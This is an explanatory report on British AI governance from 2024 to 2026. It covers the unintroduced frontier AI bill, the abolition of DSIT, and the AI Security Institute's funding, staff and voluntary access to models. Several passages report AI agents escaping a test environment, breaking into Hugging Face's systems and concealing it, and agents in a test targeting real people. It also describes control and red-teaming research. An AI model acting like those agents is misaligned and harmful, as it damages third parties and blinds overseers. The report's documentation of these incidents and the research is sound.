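# UK AI policy under Labour since 2024: the AI Security Institute, the frontier AI bill and the question of a national strategy

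## How Britain governs AI and who has been in charge since 2024

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators for data protection, finance, medicines and other fields apply existing law to the uses of AI they oversee. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the most capable models when the companies that build them agree. The Labour Party promised binding rules for those companies in its manifesto for the general election of 4 July 2024, which it won. By 6 December 2026 it had governed for almost two and a half years under two prime ministers, Keir Starmer and then Andy Burnham, without introducing a bill to create those rules. Ministers have relied instead on the Institute's voluntary testing, powers added to other laws, an investment plan and diplomacy.

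### The technology

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A bank's credit-scoring system has one use, and the financial regulator understands it, but a frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, and nobody can list all its uses in advance.

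An AI agent is a system, usually built on such a model, that carries out a task in many steps, using software and networks with little supervision. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, gives an example from the summer of 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, went online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to hide what they had done.

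The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A developer that keeps its weights private can still restrict or withdraw the model after release.

Recursive self-improvement means AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. The fear is that people would not fully understand the resulting systems or be sure they could control them. Burnham used the phrase in November 2026, when he warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

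### What Labour inherited

Very little of the AI policy Labour inherited in July 2024 was based on an Act of Parliament. The oldest part was the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan that Boris Johnson's Conservative government published in September 2021. Its three aims were to invest in the skills, data and computing power that AI needs, spread the benefits across industries and regions, and get the governance of AI right. The strategy was published fourteen months before ChatGPT was released and contained little about frontier models.

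Rishi Sunak's government dealt with regulation in a white paper (a formal statement of policy) in March 2023. Its authors wrote five principles for existing regulators to apply:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a harmful decision

Each regulator was to interpret these principles for its own field. If a lender uses AI to decide on loan applications, the Financial Conduct Authority looks at how the lender treats its customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office looks at how it uses their personal data. Ministers did not legally require regulators to follow the principles. They expected to add a duty to have "due regard" to them when parliamentary time allowed, but had not done so by the election.

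There is a good case for this design, since regulators know their own industries and can adjust guidance faster than Parliament can amend an Act. But a frontier model doesn't belong to any one industry, and while the two regulators in the example can act against the lender, neither is responsible for examining the underlying model before its developer releases it.

Sunak responded to that gap with a summit and a new institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting in 2023, at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI's abilities were accelerating. That November he hosted world leaders at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. He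 also used the summit to announce the AI Safety Institute, which Labour later renamed the AI Security Institute.

On 28 May 2024, five weeks before the election, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published a report on AI governance addressed to the next government. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the committee wanted more money for regulators and publication of the government's own analysis of gaps in their powers. It also wanted organisations to put AI models through robust independent testing before deploying them. It recommended that ministers legislate if the existing approach appeared insufficient, learning from other countries and making clear who is liable for harmful uses. Ministers were left to judge when a law was needed, so they could cite the report to support either introducing a bill or waiting.

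### How a promise becomes law

A manifesto has political force but is not legally binding. By convention, the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, does not vote down a government bill that carries out a manifesto promise. After an election, the government announces the laws it plans in the King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads at the opening of each session of Parliament, usually about once a year. The speech is also only a statement of intent. Rough records that Labour made its commitment on frontier AI in both its manifesto and the King's Speech in 2024.

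A government bill begins in Parliament when a minister introduces it at first reading. In the Commons, MPs then debate its principle at second reading, go through it clause by clause in committee, and return to the whole text at report stage and third reading. The Lords follow much the same sequence, the two Houses settle their differences, and royal assent turns the bill into an Act. A government with a large majority, such as Labour has had since 2024, controls most of the Commons timetable and can expect to pass what it introduces. Introduction is therefore the step that matters most, and when a promised bill fails to appear, the reason usually lies with ministers.

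Backbench MPs and peers can introduce bills, called private member's bills. The Commons normally sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for them. Opponents can block them by talking until the time runs out, and few become law without the government's help. Members more often use them to put a worked-out proposal in front of ministers and force a debate on it.

Ministers can also make secondary legislation, meaning detailed rules under powers an Act has already given them. Parliament can approve or reject such rules but, with rare exceptions, cannot amend them. This lets ministers regulate AI to some extent without an AI bill. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by mid-October 2026.

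Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government, cannot make law. They take evidence and publish reports, to which the government is supposed to reply within two months, and it may reject every recommendation. They also send letters, such as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), in which Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September about the Hugging Face incident. She asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments from AI companies were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements, and gave him two weeks to answer.

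Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them.

### Who has held the AI brief

Peter Kyle ran AI policy for Labour's first fourteen months as secretary of state at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in February 2023. Labour at first expanded the department, moving in two units from the Cabinet Office in July 2024. The Government Digital Service builds online public services, and the Incubator for AI makes AI tools for the civil service. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, when he moved to the business department. In the same reshuffle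 Narayan, an MP only since July 2024, replaced Feryal Clark as junior minister for AI and online safety.

Starmer announced in June 2026 that he would resign, after missteps and policy reversals cost him his party's support. In Britain, a governing party can change its leader, and therefore the prime minister, without a general election. Burnham, until recently mayor of Greater Manchester, was the only candidate to replace him, with nominations from 379 of Labour's 403 MPs, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026). Labour issued no new manifesto, so the 2024 promise is still the one on which it won its majority.

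Burnham abolished DSIT on his first day, less than three and a half years after it was created. He could do so immediately because a prime minister needs no Act of Parliament to create, merge or close a department. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Kyle, Kendall and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, among those who left the government. Of the ministers most closely concerned with AI, only Narayan stayed, with a promotion and the right to attend Cabinet, but not as a full member.

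| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 July 2024 | Starmer becomes prime minister; Kyle becomes science and technology secretary |
| 5 September 2025 | Kendall succeeds Kyle |
| 7 September 2025 | Narayan becomes junior minister for AI and online safety |
| 20 July 2026 | Burnham becomes prime minister and abolishes DSIT; Narayan becomes Minister of State for AI; Jonathan Reynolds becomes secretary of state at the enlarged business department |
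| 21 July 2026 | Reynolds takes the oath of office; the government announces the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| 24 July 2026 | Vallance returns as chair of a new AI Taskforce |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham announces a Cabinet committee on AI |

Downing Street named Reynolds secretary of state on 20 July, and Reynolds was sworn in before the King on 21 July (Privy Council, 2026), so sources differ by a day on when Reynolds took office. Reynolds had previously run the business department during Starmer's first year.

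### Which department now does what

The government divided DSIT's work among three departments. Its fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, outlines the division, and *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, also published by the government, details the minister's two portfolios.

| Department | AI and related duties |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office (secretary of state: Louise Haigh) | AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute, use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Economics Institute (with the Treasury) |
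| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Jonathan Reynolds) | "AI policy", AI Growth Zones (areas set aside for data centres), public computing power for researchers, semiconductors, Sovereign AI, and use of AI across the economy |
| Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (Lisa Nandy) | Online safety, telecoms, the Government Digital Service with its Incubator for AI, and cyber security policy |

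The boundaries are odd in places. The Cabinet Office is responsible for getting the civil service to use AI, but the team that builds AI tools for the civil service belongs to the culture department. The cybersecurity news site The Record noted that the split separated AI security work from cyber policy for the first time, which looks awkward in a year when AI agents broke into a company's systems. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)* lists online safety and the Intellectual Property Office, which is responsible for copyright, among the responsibilities of Narayan's old post, but neither is on the new list.

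It is also unclear which department is responsible for regulation. The Cabinet Office has "AI Strategy" and the business department has "AI policy", and neither half of Narayan's portfolio lists legislation or a frontier AI bill. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) summarised a September government letter that divided the work a little more clearly, giving overall strategy to the Cabinet Office and growth, innovation and infrastructure to the business department. Under that division, a frontier AI bill would seem to fall to the Cabinet Office. Narayan did answer Byrne's questions about regulation on behalf of the Cabinet Office, although Byrne's committee scrutinises the business department.

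Ministers defended the break-up by arguing that technology underpins every industry and public service, so each department should own its part. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported that Onwurah saw merit in this but feared that vital issues would slip down the agenda. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* quoted a peer's warning in the Lords that "12 months is an eternity in AI". The break-up was disruptive in the short term. The September letter conceded that, more than seven weeks on, a few policy areas and corporate functions still had no settled home.

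It is less clear whether AI policy gains from being at the centre of government. Two critics of the reorganisation draw opposite lessons from the Government Digital Service, which began in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, credits its early success to the Cabinet Office's power to push reluctant departments. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, counters that the service struggled to transform other departments from there. Both may be right about different years. Dunlop's stronger point is that Narayan used to have one united department behind him and now divides his time between two, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service.

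Reporting lines in the new centre are also complicated. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Narayan leads the AI Taskforce and Vallance chairs it. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, while Vallance reports directly to Burnham. All of them work within the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which brings together Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. The Taskforce is based there with Haigh. Ministers modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce because that body had a clear line to the prime minister, but the AI Taskforce has at least two reporting lines. Its remit is growth and better public services, while the Institute remains responsible for testing for dangerous capabilities.

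On 30 November 2026 Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI while giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions the prime minister. A Cabinet committee is a small group of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government. Burnham will chair this one, and the Prime Minister's Office said its task is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement named no other members. The committee gives Burnham a place to settle disputes between the three departments that share AI duties, including any over a frontier AI bill, which ministers across government would need to agree on before one of them could introduce it.

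## How the AI Security Institute is set up and why it was renamed

The staff of the AI Security Institute test the most capable AI models, study how these models could cause serious harm, and advise ministers. They cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one.

### From taskforce to institute

The AI Security Institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Sunak's government created in April 2023 with an initial £100 million to build up the state's own knowledge of general-purpose AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By the autumn ministers were calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced at the Bletchley summit, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Nate Burnikell, now chief strategy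 officer, was the taskforce's head of safety, according to the UK government's page *Nate Burnikell*.

Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, introduced the new body in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It would test advanced models, carry out its own safety research and share information with other governments, companies and academics, but it would not be a regulator. Six months later, according to Research Professional News, the Commons science committee praised its "impressive and growing" team and asked the next government to keep letting it recruit the staff it needed.

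### A directorate without an Act

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the Institute in 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, meaning a division of the department. No Act of Parliament created it, so a minister can rename it, change its tasks or close it with an announcement. By contrast, Parliament gave the Financial Conduct Authority its powers by law, so it can demand documents from a bank, and ministers would need another Act to take those powers away.

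Labour at first meant to change this. Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told MPs in October 2024 that the government intended to put the Institute "on a statutory footing". Three months later Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the planned frontier AI law would give the Institute a "permanent footing". Both phrases are about the Institute's survival rather than any power to compel companies to submit models.

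Ministers' later answers did not repeat the promise. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether Kyle would give the Institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use, where a business or public body uses it, and did not mention the Institute. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave the Lords a similar reply that October to a question about binding regulatory functions, and described the Institute's job as scientific research.

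The AI Security Institute's leaders have not publicly asked for more powers. In the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), they wrote that they were "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in British policy.

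Since DSIT's abolition the Institute has belonged to the Cabinet Office. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told the Lords it would be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which puts it about as close to Downing Street as the original taskforce was. On 30 November 2026 the Institute published a letter to Burnham, de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on a page that still placed the Institute in DSIT four months after the department was abolished.

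### Staff, pay and leaders

The Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It also employs policy, strategy and operations staff. Over two years it grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff", according to *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, when it hired one of the Institute's strategists as chief executive.

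Ordinary civil service pay would not attract many of these people, so the AI Security Institute pays technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", according to its *Careers* page. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, but not of the allowance, to their pensions. The total is still less than AI companies offer, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute has been effective at bringing top technical people into government.

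The Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, while policy and operations staff must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. Security vetting is a greater obstacle, because the common levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reported that experts who have not lived in the country for long may therefore be unable to share what they know in classified settings. This problem matters more as the Institute does more national security work. Rigid promotion rules also frustrate staff.

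The institute's leadership has changed quickly. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, took charge of AI across DSIT in August 2025, according to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* interpreted the appointment as reinforcing the focus on national security. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, after less than a year, and Henry de Zoete became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

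De Zoete is a technology entrepreneur who helped set up the Institute under Sunak. He had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*). A Labour government's choice of a director with this background suggests that the Institute has support in both main parties.

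Most of the Institute's scientific leaders have also left their posts. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led governance work at OpenAI. From August 2025 she split her time between the Institute and Downing Street, where she was Starmer's AI adviser (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the Institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, left to start a nonprofit in California. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* listed five people first: Ilott, Leung, Irving and the research directors Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield. By October 2026 only Summerfield still held the same post.

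### The Institute's own money

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed its funding as £66 million per financial year. It also advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing equipment, but this equipment belongs to a national programme that other researchers also use.

In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets several years ahead, the Treasury allocated £240 million to the Institute, according to Civil Service World. The money comes out of a £2 billion settlement for AI that runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30, Highways Magazine reported. Spread evenly over those four years, that is £60 million a year, slightly less than the Institute already had.

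The Budget of October 2026 changed that. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the Institute, without saying over how many years. If all of it falls within the same four years, the average rises to £90 million. The Treasury listed the other security projects separately:

| Recipient in the October 2026 package | Amount |
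|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative, including a new laboratory | £165 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents in cyber defence | £60 million |
| A centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |

Ministers often quote a larger number. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the Budget had provided "another £500 million" for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Institute's £120 million is less than a quarter of that. The Office also mentioned £200 million from the last Spending Review. If it meant the 2025 review, that is less than the £240 million the Institute alone received in it, so the two figures must cover different spending.

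### The change of name

Kyle announced the new name on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Ten days later he gave his reasons in a letter to Onwurah.

Kyle (2025) wrote that the Institute concentrated on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that its name should reflect this. He also thought the change matched what the public expected of such a body. He linked it to the economy as well, arguing that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI, which his department had just set out in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, without reducing the risks.

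The Institute's remit now explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech, which Kyle said other DSIT programmes were addressing. These programmes included the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funded ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems, and work on AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what its supplier claims.

Crime became a larger part of the Institute's work. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He probably chose this wording because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open-weight model a few weeks earlier. In a statement to both Houses (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle praised American companies for leading the way on security risks but said Britain had to scrutinise all models regardless of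 origin.

The renaming may also have had a diplomatic motive. Days earlier, at an AI summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had criticised hand-wringing about safety, and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Dropping "safety" from the name and promising to stay away from freedom of speech would have pleased the American government, which dropped "safety" from the name of its own equivalent body that June. However, Kyle never gave this as a reason, and the inference rests mostly on the dates.

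Critics objected that "security" covers less than "safety". According to Rough, the government had earlier interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms, whether accidental or deliberate. The examples in Kyle's list are all things that people do on purpose. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* similarly argued that "safety" also covers misinformation from chatbots and the wider effects of AI on society. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes, who has campaigned for an AI law, thought the change damaged public trust, and his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026) calls the change "not helpful".

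### How much of the work changed

Kyle told the press that the Institute's work "won't change", and told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Those statements aren't quite right about bias. When Sunak's government launched the Institute in November 2023, it listed bias and misinformation among the risks to examine, alongside the loss of human control over AI. In February 2024 the Institute published an early case study of bias in language models' career advice.

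But bias was never a large part of the programme. The Institute's first published round of model tests, in May 2024, covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, AI agents' abilities and the strength of models' safeguards. All four could have counted as security work when Kyle renamed the Institute nine months later.

The research areas listed on the AI Security Institute's About page in June 2026 are broader than the new name suggests. They include cyber misuse and safeguards, but also human influence (how AI could sway people's views and reduce their autonomy) and societal resilience (how society can cope as critical sectors adopt AI). The institute has also published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*. TechRadar's worry about the effects on society was therefore only partly justified.

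Three more of the listed areas concern what models might do without a criminal or spy directing them. Alignment research examines whether AI systems reliably behave as people intend. Control research is about ways to supervise systems that may not behave as intended. Autonomy research measures, among other things, whether models can copy themselves or evade oversight. Kyle had also covered such risks in his letter, warning that they could come "from the models themselves".

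In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he was leaving, Irving described how this side of the Institute grew. Soon after he arrived, the Institute formed a team to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The team later split into several because different risks called for different methods. Developers already had safeguards against the misuse of models in biology, so researchers could try to break those safeguards. No developer had defences against a model that resisted control, so one group had to simulate the defences while another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using monitoring systems of that kind.

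These changes followed the state of the science, and Irving does not connect them with the renaming. Overall, the Institute gained a crime team, was told more firmly to test foreign and open-weight models, and lost a small line of work on bias. The loss of the bias work may have grown since, because Kyle justified it by pointing to other parts of DSIT. DSIT no longer exists, and the UK government's fact sheet on redistributing its functions mentions neither the fairness programme nor AI assurance.

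### Grants for outside researchers

The Institute also funds outside research through three main programmes. One is the Systemic Safety Grants, which the Conservatives announced in May 2024 with a planned total of £8.5 million. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. "Systemic" refers to the wider systems in which people use AI, such as a health service or an electricity grid, where harm can occur even if the model works as designed.

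The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, three weeks after the renaming. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that it offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 for work on problems such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. DSIT invited researchers and non-profit organisations from anywhere in the world to apply and gave priority to ideas that would not go ahead without the money.

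The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which started with £15 million in 2025. The government argued that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund has since grown to over £27 million, according to The Alignment Project, and makes grants of up to £1 million, or more in some cases. Its advisers' fields include cognitive science, learning theory and the branch of computer science that studies what can be mathematically proved about a program.

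Only part of this is British public money. The other backers include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, several charities, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Companies whose models the Institute tests therefore help fund research it organises. Their money goes into a shared fund for outside researchers, which is much less worrying than paying the Institute directly for tests. Still, the Institute would look more independent if it did not need OpenAI's money, because it has to report problems it finds in OpenAI's models.

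### Inside government and close to the companies

The Institute's present design lets it take on new work quickly. In October 2026 Narayan announced that it would help plan how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A month later Burnham gave it the job of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and offered its expertise to other countries. A statutory body might have had to check first whether its Act allowed this work. Irving says the internal friction has eased because good results persuaded officials to give the Institute more freedom.

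Because the institute is inside government, its technical advice also reaches the people making decisions. In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the wording of the commitments AI companies were about to make at the 2024 summit in Seoul. An outside academic might have seen the text only after publication.

Good staff also matter because the Institute's access to models may depend on them. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that developers gave the Institute early access to their models because they respected it. A regulator with legal powers can get through a bad year for recruitment because companies must still answer its questions. The Institute doesn't have those powers, so if its best researchers leave, it could lose both their work and its access to models.

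Some members of the Institute's Alignment Team, including researchers from the group that had run the Alignment Project, have already left with Irving to join his nonprofit, Resolution. Resolution then won a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The grant is larger than the Institute's annual budget, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

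Many of the people best able to test frontier models learned how by building them, and the Institute's website advertises its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which officials come to see an issue as the industry does, often without noticing. In early 2024, a Lords committee asked for stronger governance in DSIT and the regulators to guard against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

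Irving's account suggests that this can happen, and that people can get over it. When he left Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that "a bad take", blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders", and says that groupthink helps keep the companies' own safety work within a narrow range. Moving to the Institute changed his mind, which counts in favour of hiring people from AI companies as long as they don't make up the whole leadership. Beaumont came from intelligence, and de Zoete from politics and business.

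Dependence on ministers is harder to manage. Irving wrote that the room for useful government action had seemed to shrink for some years before it recently "expanded enormously". The Institute's legal position stayed the same throughout, so it was politicians' wishes that had changed. Publication can also depend on ministers. The public saw the Institute's November 2026 letter on the growing risks because Burnham asked for its release on the afternoon he gave evidence to MPs. No law would have required a less worried prime minister to ask for that.

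Parliament has also had difficulty reaching the Institute. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet its staff for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a reply, which proposed a date when MPs would be away. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, told de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The closure of DSIT and a change of director over the same period may explain the delay.

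## How the Institute gets access to models and what its tests have found

The AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. Its researchers have measured a steep rise in models' ability to hack and found ways past the safeguards of leading models. In July 2026 they had to shut down one of their tests after AI agents began targeting real people.

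### One evaluation from start to finish

The Institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 are a recent example of how the process works.

Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described voluntary collaborations with the Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test and strengthen the safeguards on their models. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with the Institute in December 2025, and Microsoft began a partnership with it in May 2026, according to the Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*.

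Developers decide how much access to give the Institute. For the work on safeguards, OpenAI and Anthropic provided "deep system access", which goes beyond what a customer gets. The Institute also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released, with the cyber safeguards switched off. These safeguards include classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Researchers switch them off to find out what the model itself can do, which matters if a criminal gets past the safeguards or a spy steals the model.

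*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that testing ran from 10 to 13 November. A typical successful attempt took more than fifteen hours, so the four days left little time to redo anything that went wrong.

The Institute does much of its cyber testing on ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Researchers give an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work through the steps alone. They run the same task many times, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. They then use software to search the transcripts, which are logs of what each agent did, for passages a person should read.

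The findings then go to the company and to government. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, they inform day-to-day contact with AI companies, national security officials and other countries. The company has no duty to act on the findings or to wait for them before releasing the model.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of the last day of testing. The Institute published a blog post and a technical report on 1 December, roughly two weeks after the launch, so customers could not have learned the results before the model's release, although OpenAI could have.

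### When companies have agreed and refused

The Institute's access to models was patchy at first. In early 2024 it began testing models before their release, but that May the Commons science committee found that some developers had not given the Institute access. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee thought this broke the agreement reached at the Bletchley summit and wanted the next government to name the companies responsible. When Anthropic disclosed that it had shared a model with the Institute before launch, MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called it "a rare move".

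Such moves later became more common:

| Date | Model | Did the Institute get access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes, in a joint test with its American counterpart |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Yes, in a joint test with its American counterpart |
| November 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, to an early version |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, while Anthropic kept it from general release |
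| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Yes |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | No |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes |

The high point of the Institute's access was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had held back because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in software. The Financial Times' *UK in talks with Anthropic over Mythos access for banks* reported that the British government was the only one outside the United States known to have had access to it, through the Institute.

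Less than five months later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving the Institute access first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* said, citing the Financial Times, that comparable American organisations did get access. The Financial Times called this the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the Institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with what MPs found in 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* made the narrower claim that it was a first for Anthropic's models.

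Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. The Cabinet Office did not criticise the company, and said the Institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In private, British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported a fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

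In June 2026 the American government showed that it could cut off access when it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign users. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. If that report is right, the Institute needs the American government's consent as well as the company's. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had argued a month earlier that any British AI strategy relying on the Institute for more than two years was "unserious".

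The November tests showed that OpenAI was still cooperating, but they covered only its models. The Institute wrote that it expected to test other companies' models later.

The Institute can download open-weight models without asking the developer, but it usually gets them at the same time as everyone else, when the developer can no longer recall them. In July 2026 it found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

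### What the Institute cannot do

The Institute has no legal right to test models, so it depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November. Mythos 5.1 showed how easily a company can withhold that goodwill. After the Mythos 5.1 report, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that such an institute "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory.

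The Institute also has no right to see a company's records when something goes wrong. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap in British policy. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Institute had no legal right to see OpenAI's logs. In September, Onwurah's committee was still asking ministers which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

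If the Institute thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees, the company decides. The Institute can warn the company, tell ministers or publish what it found. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that the Institute's role was to build evidence and inform the government's decisions. Ministers might struggle to act on that evidence even if it convinced them, because the business committee also listed a "power to stop" among the gaps.

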